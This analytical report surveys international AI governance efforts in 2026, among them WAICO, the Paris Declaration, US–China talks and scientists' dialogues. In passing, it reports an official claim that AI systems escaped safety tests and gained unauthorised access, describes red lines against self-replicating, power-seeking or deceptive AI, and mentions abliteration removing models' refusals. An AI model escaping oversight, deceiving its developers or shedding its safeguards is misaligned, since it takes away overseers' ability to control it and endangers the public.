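| OpenAI's call, September | The United States, through CAISI | Probably governments, which already fund the institutes | Countries should share measurements but keep their own laws | Outside the existing network, though the standards should favour no country |

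All four place conditions on how developers work, but none addresses whether anyone should build more capable models at all. A government that wanted to discuss a halt would be joining a forum that already assumes development will continue.

### Who would control the examiner

Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, objects that Hassabis's plan would give companies too much influence over how the body is run, funded and organised. In her view, companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones assessing its risks and deciding how much risk society accepts. She wants governments to develop their own experts and create an independent institution to monitor the market.

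The proponents can answer that outsiders would hold most of the seats on Hassabis's board. Altman also rejects self-regulation by developers. He writes that citizens and their elected representatives should make the rules, not the laboratories that build the technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is closer to Ramos. In June he argued for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models, and he later called for slower development.

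An independent majority on the board answers the objection that companies alone would judge the risks, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about funding. If five laboratories each voluntarily paid a fifth of the budget, one that disliked a review could leave, and the body would lose a fifth of its income. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but only a government could impose one. Hassabis has also left open how the board's members would be chosen.

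Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, doubts that a voluntary body would work. He points out that international standards on banking and money laundering worked because countries that ignored them faced penalties. Without penalties, he says, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis's second stage would add a penalty, since a company that failed the test would lose access to the American market. But that stage depends on the US government, which has so far been unwilling.

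Foreign governments worry about being excluded. TechCentral notes that nothing in Hassabis's plan gives South Africa or any other African country a say in a board that could decide which models reach them. The board might be independent of the laboratories and still answer to the US government.

### Washington's response

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June lets developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, the same period that Hassabis later proposed. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences. Tanner and colleagues observe that the order does not mention testing and gives the leading role to the Treasury and two security agencies, while CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House adviser on AI until the end of June, said "there will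 not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The White House got several fierce competitors to sign one text, which would have been harder for a host without power over them. An external auditor could also partly meet Ramos's objection, depending on who chooses and pays the auditor. But the accord is between a government and companies, and it does not create the international forum that the developers wanted.

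The United States has convened other countries more on supply than on safety. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new partners, including Germany and the EU, joined at a second summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department has invited bids for projects worth $1 million to $50 million each to build a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals. Panama's ports and customs service will try it first.

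On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. The Turkish broadcaster A News lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure, reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, and set up working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and security. Reducing dependence is a stated goal, and it most obviously concerns China. Britain signed, though it had refused to sign the Paris summit statement, and so did Singapore and the Emirates, which trade heavily with China.

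### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Shanghai government's account, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and develop AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction".

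The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. That accounts for 28 of the 29 founders. The reports name no Western government, though Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, comes closest. Yangcheng Evening News' *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the signatories, and UN Secretary-General Guterres attended. The United States had sent only an adviser to the UN Dialogue the week before.

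The founding members are all states, with no developers among them. China instead reaches companies through the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai the day after the signing, with more than 300 product launches planned. An intergovernmental body can still influence Chinese developers through the Chinese government, but it has no similar route to American developers.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed design with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. They recorded who could join each one and scored how strongly its founding text emphasised different principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. They combined the scores into a single number:

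orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN Dialogue and panel 0, the Bletchley summit −1 and the EU's AI law −2. Only WAICO and an earlier Chinese declaration combined membership open to every state with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. The Western-led bodies mostly ask members to share certain values, but WAICO has no such condition. The researchers read this as a bet that many governments will prefer an organisation open to any state, and do not predict whether they will.

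The scale makes WAICO look more extreme than it is. Three principles can add to the score and only two can reduce it, so a body that gave full weight to all five would score +1. WAICO is one point above that, and the UN is one point below. The paper is also limited because its authors, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote it before the signing and relied on China's founding statement. Such statements are usually broader than the texts governments later negotiate.

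WAICO scored 1 out of 5 on institutional machinery because China had not specified a charter, a budget or voting rules. The founding agreement fills part of that gap. Until the members settle who pays and who decides, it is hard to judge how much influence China will have as the proposer and host. Opening membership to every state is a form of process neutrality, but China had chosen development as the main subject before any other state joined.

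### What each side offers to attract members

| Forum | What a member gains | What it concedes | Main weakness of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's proposed forum | Stable access to frontier models | It follows standards made under American leadership | Washington could still cut off access |
| Pax Silica | Closer links to allied suppliers of chips and minerals, and some money for projects | It depends less on suppliers its partners distrust | Poor countries with no part in the supply chain have little to trade |
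| WAICO | Help with access and skills, and a seat without a test of values | It lends weight to an organisation that China proposed and hosts | No published budget for the help |

A country can join both US-led and China-led forums. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, led by the United States, in June and WAICO, led by China, in July. Belonging to both benefits Kazakhstan but weakens both conveners, because a member that can get help from one has less reason to accept a demanding rule from the other.

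*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an earlier version of Altman's bargain, in which only countries with internationally certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Like the trade limits in the ozone treaty, this would penalize countries that stay out. Belfield points out that many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies, while every item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has at least six manufacturers. A few governments could therefore withhold chips quite effectively.

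Models are harder to withhold because some developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can take them back. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, argues that broad access makes AI more secure, and his company released its latest model this way. Each such release reduces what a convener can demand in return for access.

In a hypothetical case, a country values access to the best American models at 10 a year and the burden of following the forum's rules at 4. If the best free model is worth 5, the country gains 6 by joining and 5 by staying out, so it joins. If a Chinese company then releases a free model worth 8, the country does better by staying out. Joining is worthwhile only if the value of the American models exceeds that of the best free model by more than 4.

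The country also has to believe that the access will last. Suppose the free model is still worth 5, but the country expects Washington to cut off its access one year in five, when it would have to use the free model instead. Joining is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 − 4 = 5 on average, no better than staying out. The June shutdown, which created much of the demand for a forum, therefore also reduced the value of what the forum could offer. Hassabis's plan would make such decisions more predictable, since the body would test models against a published protocol and manage repairs to any flaws found later. But the plan would leave in place the export-control powers that Lutnick used.

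An offer of access to AI is least likely to persuade China, the country that a US-led forum would most need to win over. China has its own developers, and Washington has been tightening the limits on China's access to chips. WAICO has the same difficulty persuading the United States, which does not need China's help to gain access to AI.

### Two rivals without a convener

The two governments have meanwhile begun to talk directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to prepare for President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). After the visit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents. It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree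 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The US and Chinese presidents take turns as host, and no third party invites the participants, chairs the sessions or drafts a text. They met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Because they alternate, neither side gains a lasting advantage from choosing the setting.

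In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings. The Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to be able to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Mint's shorter report, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, gives the same aims.

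Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

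The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one contains a specific military promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If one side later let an AI system launch a drone strike, the other could not point to agreed text that forbade it, and the two might disagree about whether the strike was "major".

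The talks do better on participation than any of the AI summits because both presidents took part. Trust is harder to judge, but the incident channel could provide some evidence if either side uses it. For example, if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese electricity supplier's network, a prompt warning from the US government would help China limit the damage, but it would also reveal what the agents could do. Sending the warning anyway would be better evidence of trust than the friendly statements in Shenzhen.

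Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the rivalry would not affect the military understanding. He may be right, since neither country would gain from a war that a machine started by mistake. Exchanging methods for testing commercial models will be harder, because the methods could reveal how far ahead a developer is.

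Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He could still want guardrails with Xi if he objects more to rules made by many governments than to a deal he negotiates himself. Under such a deal, other governments would have no part in writing the rules for models their citizens use. A neutral third party could still help the two rivals, for example by keeping the record of incidents or running a test that neither would accept from the other. Neither country has publicly asked for a third party so far.

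## The Paris Declaration of November 2026, signed by states and developers together

On 9 November 2026 President Macron chaired a meeting, held largely by video, at which heads of government and company chiefs signed a single list of duties. France calls the text the Paris Call, and the Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration. At the Seoul summit, companies and governments had signed separate documents. France had spent the autumn pressing other governments to test frontier models together, so it came to the meeting with a goal.

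### From a refused G7 group to an open text

On 22 September the Dutch government published a call for control of frontier AI by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists three demands:

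1. Companies should adopt transparent safety measures, including compulsory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should think about creating an international body. It would write standards, check compliance and call governments together whenever AI passed capability thresholds they had agreed on.

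The leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore were among those who signed the call. France did not sign, nor did the United States, China, Britain, Japan or India. Yet the November declaration lists the call among the efforts that prepared the ground for it.

On the day the call appeared, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. The next day, the heads of two leading American developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked the Security Council for international cooperation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them. Amodei said that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any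 one company". Both companies had released new models in the days since their CEOs called for a slower pace.

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, was trying to set up a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. On the scale of four degrees, the group was a capability to build. The digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told French senators she had held two ministerial meetings in September and October to win support for it. The United States would not join the other six members in a statement and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). On 20 October France published a summary that mentioned the group, but only in its own name as G7 president.

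A joint G7 statement needed the agreement of all seven governments, whereas a text open for signature needed only those willing to sign. Canada had also taken the landmine ban out of a consensus forum, but it gave governments more than a year to prepare, while France gave them a few days. Jiji Press' *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け* (2026) reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the French notice had arrived in the second half of the previous week. By contrast, France held a year of consultations before the 2015 climate conference.

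About 50 people took part, including the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary, and executives from seven companies. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) points out that no EU official was on the list, although the EU writes the AI rules that apply in France.

### What the signatories promised

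The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is labelled a "diplomatic statement", so even the verb "commit" expresses a political promise that no court would enforce. A signatory can still break that promise, whereas to "recognize" the value of something is to promise nothing. The table sorts the main clauses by verb.

| Subject | Who acts | Operative words | What an outsider could check |
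|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Policymakers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | Whether a framework appears; the text sets no date |
| Findings of evaluations | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Whether the shared public repository opens and fills |
| National safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Compliance, but only where a national authority has set or recognised standards |
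| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Whether each company publishes them |
| Outside evaluation | Developers | Commit to support it "where appropriate" | Very little, since companies judge what is appropriate |
| Means to shut models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | Little without access to the company |
| Removal of safeguards from models | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | Nothing |
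| Liability for large-scale damage | Policymakers | "recognize the need" | Nothing |
| Sharing incident reports | All signatories | "recognize the value" | Nothing |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Policymakers | "commit to offer" | Whether each government opens one |

The evaluation framework is to concentrate on two kinds of danger. The first is misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second, which includes loss of control, comes from the model itself as it becomes more autonomous or pursues aims its developers did not intend. The signatories point to the existing network of national testing institutes for the technical work.

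A standard format for results would be useful even without any new rule. Suppose one institute reports that a model completed 40% of its hacking tasks and another rates the same model a "moderate" risk. Nobody can tell whether the two findings agree. If both institutes ran the same tasks and published the scores, a government without its own institute could compare them. But the promise covers only "non-sensitive" findings, and the text does not specify who decides what is sensitive. A developer might want to withhold results that are merely embarrassing as well as those that are dangerous.

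The clause on national standards has the strongest wording in the declaration. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with those standards throughout a model's life, overseen by national authorities and with independent evaluation. But the promise is only as demanding as each country's standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. The companies with the most capable models may therefore have the weakest obligations under the clause, unless they follow the standards of the other countries where they sell those models.

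Developers also promise to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate", and in line with existing practices. Under this wording, a company could claim to have kept the promise whether it let evaluators examine an unreleased model for a month or gave them two days with a product already on sale.

The duty to build in a means of shutting models down goes further than most earlier texts because it covers training and internal use as well as released products. A rule that only restricted sales would not cover a powerful model that a company kept for its own research. However, the clause does not say when companies must shut a model down. It would complement the companies' Seoul promise to halt development if risks grew too high, which would be hard to keep without a working means of shutdown.

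The shutdown duty applies only to operations within the developer's control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies that the company cannot switch off. They can also use a technique known as abliteration to remove the model's trained refusals of dangerous requests. Developers "acknowledge" this risk and the benefits of open models in the same sentence, but promise no countermeasure. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Mistral AI, which publishes some of its own, signed the declaration.

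The declaration's heading on incident reporting is stronger than the details below it. The signatories "are committed to" sharing information and to early warning systems, but the sentences that follow only recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". That phrase is the closest the declaration comes to the group France had wanted from the G7.

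The governments' firmest promise was to offer employees and others confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks, without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Outsiders can check whether each government opens such a channel. The promise would probably give the least protection to an employee in San Francisco, who could send a report to Ottawa or Paris but would still depend on American law if fired. Governments promised nothing on liability. They only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, although ABC Color reported that policymakers had committed themselves to clarifying this.

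There are no deadlines for any of this. Libnanews (2026) also found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement.

### Who signed

The official versions differ on the signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, describes the list as open and "being updated". The Dutch version is dated 10 November.

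| | Canadian version | Dutch version |
|---|---|---|
| States on both lists | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six |
| States on one list only | None | Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
| Companies on both lists | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | The same nine |
| Companies on one list only | Sakana AI | None |
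| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri | None |
| "Verification" among the areas that need urgent results | No | Yes |

By the Japanese government's account, the Dutch list is wrong about Japan, although a later list would normally be more reliable. Kihara told reporters on 10 November that Japan was still considering its response, and ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that Japan did not join the declaration. The nine states on the Dutch list are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so whoever compiled it may have copied the list of participants. If so, Britain and Sierra Leone may also be there by mistake. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the call, but that does not establish that Britain signed the declaration.

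Ten governments took part, nine through a leader and the United States through a minister. Six certainly signed the declaration, Japan and the United States did not, and it is unclear whether the other two did. The safest count of companies that signed is nine, with one more possible.

The dispute over "verification" concerns an early sentence that lists the areas where the signatories want "tangible and immediate results". The Canadian and Dutch versions both include transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but only the Dutch one adds verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also includes it and, as the convener's own English text, is the best evidence that the word belongs there. Canada seems to have published its version about an hour before the Élysée did, so the drafters may have added the word late.

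Verification means checking whether the signatories have done what they promised. The September call had proposed an international body to do this. The declaration mentions verification in describing what participants agreed was urgent, but none of its three commitments assigns the task to anyone. A government that later asked for inspections could still cite the mention to argue that the signatories had already accepted the need for them.

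Five of the nine companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, but one of them, Mistral AI, has not published the safety framework it promised there. The declaration praises those commitments as groundwork but does not call on signatories to meet any that are overdue. Only Mistral and Cohere are headquartered in countries that certainly signed. For the other seven companies, the declaration does not pair the company's promise with one from the government that can compel that company to act.

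### Who did not sign, and the reasons they gave

Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI. The United States has given reasons for opposing related plans, but none of them refers to this declaration. In September, Trump objected to global regulation in general, which he thought would stifle growth. In October, an unnamed White House official called the proposed G7 group vaguely defined and likely to create unnecessary bureaucracy, and pointed to the president's own Super Intelligence Force. These objections make the American decision not to sign unsurprising, but the administration might have had other reasons.

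Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who attended the meeting, wants to exchange testing methods and incident warnings with China, much as the Paris signatories want to do among themselves. The declaration's subject therefore cannot have been the only obstacle. The administration may object more to a forum that other governments set up and run than to this kind of cooperation.

The published lists give no reason for the absence of China, Google, Meta and xAI, and do not show whether France invited them. Google and Meta had sent senior figures to the G7 lunch at Évian in June. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) names ten companies at that lunch, and the other eight are all on the Canadian list of signatories. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord of September, so they do not generally refuse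 voluntary promises.

Japan gave the fullest explanation. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the meeting that Japan shared the aim of making frontier AI safe, and she named loss of control as a security problem. But she said there could be various ways to reach that aim, including different forms of oversight, and that governments should discuss them further in international forums. Kihara added that Japan should not prejudge a particular approach at this stage.

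This best fits the clause on national standards, which assumes that authorities will oversee developers and that independent evaluators will examine their models. A country that relies more on guidance and cooperation with companies could want the same safety and still hesitate to sign. According to Le Hénanff's account of the G7 talks, only the United States held back from the statement on a testing group. If she is right, Japan was willing to help build a shared capability (the second half of the September call) but not to endorse a model of supervision (its first demand).

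The short notice is another possible explanation. A government that receives an invitation late in one week and a finished text the next Monday may need more time to consult its ministries, whatever it thinks of the content. Takaichi also had a reason to attend that was unrelated to the declaration, since she had been criticized for missing a G7 leaders' video conference on 2 October. Her presence is therefore weak evidence of how much support France had. Japan now plans to host its own AI summit as soon as it can.

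### What the stated goal gained and cost

In November, France obtained a more specific text on frontier risk than India had in February. The Paris Declaration, signed by governments and developers, addressed loss of control, named the weapons the signatories feared, and extended a duty to training and internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic also made promises to governments other than their own. France secured the agreement within weeks of the American refusal in the G7, which would have blocked it under a unanimity rule.

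The text is much softer than the September call, however.

| Subject | Call by 21 countries and the European Commission | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Compulsory | Compliance with whatever national standards exist |
| Outside evaluators | Sufficient access to assess the risks | Support where appropriate |
| Serious incidents | Governments should share reports | Signatories recognise the value of sharing them |
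| International body | Consider one that sets standards and verifies compliance | Explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Developers' signatures | None | Nine or ten companies |

The companies' participation may partly explain the softer wording. The September signatories were telling developers what to do, while in November the developers had to accept each duty themselves, and most of the qualifying phrases are in the clauses that apply to them. But France and Britain had not signed the September call either, so the softer wording could also reflect what governments wanted. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts, so they evidently considered the two compatible.

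Some critics would call the declaration a poor trade, because France gave up compulsory testing for the signatures of companies that had mostly made similar promises before. That criticism is fair for disclosure and outside evaluation, which add little to the Seoul commitments, but less fair for the shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels. France also had no compulsory rule to give up, since the September call could not bind any developer.

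France probably lost fewer participants because of the goal than the short list of signatories suggests. Washington had already said no in the G7, and a neutral invitation would not have changed its view of the group. Germany, Australia, Spain, Singapore and the European Commission had all signed the bolder call, so a goal they shared is unlikely to explain their absence. Late notice, a small guest list or a decision to wait is more plausible. The declaration is still open, so France can find out which it was by giving those governments time and asking them to sign.

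The weakening of the goal itself is harder to excuse. France wanted a standing group to test models and share incidents, but it got an agreement to consider whether some mechanism would be useful. France plans to raise the group again in the G7 in December, the last month of its presidency. Le Hénanff says France will also pursue the work in Europe through its national AI evaluation institute, INESIA, and the public research institute Inria. If the two institutes began publishing results in the promised format, other signatories would have something definite to join. An unflattering result about a signatory's own model would be the first good evidence that the participants trust the arrangement.

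### Britain takes the subject to the G20

Britain had presented itself as a neutral party in September. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham wanted to use the G20 presidency to seek a global agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. By 30 November, when he told MPs about the "Manchester Compact", he had chosen its four safeguards. The two roles need not conflict, since the credible mediator in Kydd's trust game also has a view of the outcome. But other governments may find it harder to see Britain as a broker now that it has written the outline.

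Three of the four safeguards match parts of the Paris text: the ability to step in when AI goes wrong, openness about risks and incidents, and checks by independent experts. The G20 would test much of the same content, but the United States and China are both members, so Britain cannot exclude them as France could. G20 leaders normally adopt declarations by consensus, so any member could block the compact.

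Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report of early December, describes the British plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. Such a coalition would avoid the veto, but it would look much like the Paris Declaration with more governments. Britain could try for consensus first and open the text for signature if that failed, as France did after the G7 talks. A government that disliked the compact would then know that its objection could not stop the others.

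Burnham has also said that safety measures cannot wait for the summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa de sub controlul*. He has already spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, so Britain is in contact with one of the companies missing from the Paris lists. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) says that he is offering other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and has asked companies to work with it on independent evaluation. The institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Governments will then have almost a year to criticise a technical text before they have to decide on a political one, far more time than France gave them in November.

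## Expert dialogues and open letters, whose participants bind no government

A scientist who signs a statement at a private meeting gives only a personal opinion, whereas a prime minister who signs a G20 declaration has to defend it at home. Conveners outside government can therefore ask for a strong statement without requiring anyone to give up a national position, though governments are free to ignore the result.

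### Scientists from China and the West

The International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The Safe AI Forum, which runs them, began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and is now an independent non-profit (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). Its funders include the Packard Foundation, an American charity, which gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

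The organisers seem to choose scientists by reputation. Andrew Yao, who heads institutes in Shanghai and at Tsinghua University, signed the first three statements, and Geoffrey Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Famous names make a statement harder to dismiss in either country. But scientists who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to come, so the signatures do not show how many researchers in China or the West would agree.

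In Beijing the group drew red lines. It wanted nobody to develop AI systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. This was a result, the most demanding of the four degrees of taking a position. In Venice the scientists added a way to enforce it, which Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reprints in full:

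1. Developers would show their national authorities that a system will not cross a red line. Lower capability levels would serve as early warnings. If the red line were a model that could copy itself across networks, for example, completing half the necessary steps in a test might trigger one.
2. Above that level, a developer would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the chance of harm is low. Governments could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release.
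3. An international body would bring national safety authorities together and ensure that states adopted minimum measures, such as registering models. It could later set standards for checking compliance, and states could make access to their markets depend on it.
4. Governments, companies and philanthropists would pay for independent research on safety and verification, eventually equal to a third of AI research and development.

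The table compares these demands, dated 8 September 2024, with official texts that came later.

| Demand in Venice | Closest later official text | What the later text lacks |
|---|---|---|
| International body for standards and compliance | Call by 21 countries and the European Commission, September 2026 | A decision to create the body, since the signatories only asked UN members to consider it |
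| Outside audits before release | The same call, and the Paris Declaration of November 2026 | A firm duty in Paris, where developers promised support "where appropriate" |
| Incident reports and contingency plans | US–China incident channel, September 2026 | A published procedure |
| Expert approval before further training | No equivalent in the New Delhi or Paris declarations | The whole demand |
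| Research funds worth a third of AI research and development | No equivalent in the New Delhi or Paris declarations | The whole demand |

The resemblances do not prove that the scientists influenced anyone. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* attributes the growing calls for safety evaluations and common standards to the cybersecurity incidents of 2026. The Venice group also said it was building on companies' existing voluntary commitments, so some of the scientists' ideas came from companies.

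Expert dialogues may influence governments through individual participants. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN scientific panel, also took part in the Venice dialogue. But a government that dislikes the red lines may doubt his neutrality on the panel.

Gardels compares the dialogues to Pugwash, the meetings of Eastern and Western scientists that began in 1957. He says those meetings influenced several arms-control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The precedent is encouraging, but Gardels has a reason to choose a flattering comparison, because he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting.

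Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and a centre at Tsinghua have held a track-two dialogue on AI in national security, in which experts take part as individuals and do not bind their governments or employers. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that these talks helped prepare the official US–China meeting on military AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they don't explain how. Their claim is still easier to believe than any influence inferred from the resemblances in the table, because officials from the same two countries went on to discuss closely related subjects.

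### Signed statements and unattributed remarks

The Forum for Cooperation on AI brings together officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States with experts from companies, universities and civil society. China is not a member. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, founded the forum in 2019, and it had held 29 dialogues by March 2026. Participants meet under the Chatham House rule, which lets them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

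Under this rule an official can admit that a government's testing programme is failing. Readers learn that a participant thinks so, but not whether that person runs the programme or competes with it. The published summaries can also contain very little detail. The October 2023 summary records that participants ranked the areas where countries most needed to cooperate, but omits the ranking.

The public statements from the scientists' dialogues show that Yao and Hinton accepted the same red lines, which is valuable because one works in China and the other in Canada. The statements do not reveal what either disputed or gave up during the drafting.

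IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, suggests the Chatham House rule to help people speak freely, and advises facilitators not to seem judgmental about particular views. Seeming non-judgmental is harder when the convener wants a signed statement by the end of the week, because every dissenter is then an obstacle to it. Organisers should also make sure participants understand the limits of each other's influence. A researcher who favours caution cannot stop an employer from releasing a model, and participants who don't understand this might take the release as a sign of bad faith.

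The Forum for Cooperation on AI takes positions but doesn't ask the officials to sign them. In 2021 its leaders published a report under their own names, with 15 recommendations on regulation, standards and joint research. A convener can therefore hold a neutral discussion and argue for a result afterwards, as long as readers can tell the two apart. Participants might speak less freely if they expected their remarks to be used to support a recommendation they opposed.

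### An industry body with a condition of entry

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Developers must show a commitment to safety to join. That principle leaves members free to disagree about testing, delays and regulation. Canada set a stricter condition in 1997, when only governments that had endorsed a landmine ban could vote on the treaty.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in 2024. xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developers were not among its six members, but they may never have applied, so their absence does not show that they failed the condition. Chinese developers also had less reason to feel invited, because the Forum offered in its founding text to support work at the G7, the OECD and a US–EU council, none of which includes China.

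Rivals who have all accepted the principle may find it easier to compare test results. But the forum's members are then least likely to hear from developers that care less about safety, whose practices should worry them most. The founding companies also gave themselves the task of arranging the forum's charter, governance and funding. Ramos's objection to Hassabis's proposed standards body, that companies should not be the only judges of their own risks, applies here too.

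### The employees who asked for tools

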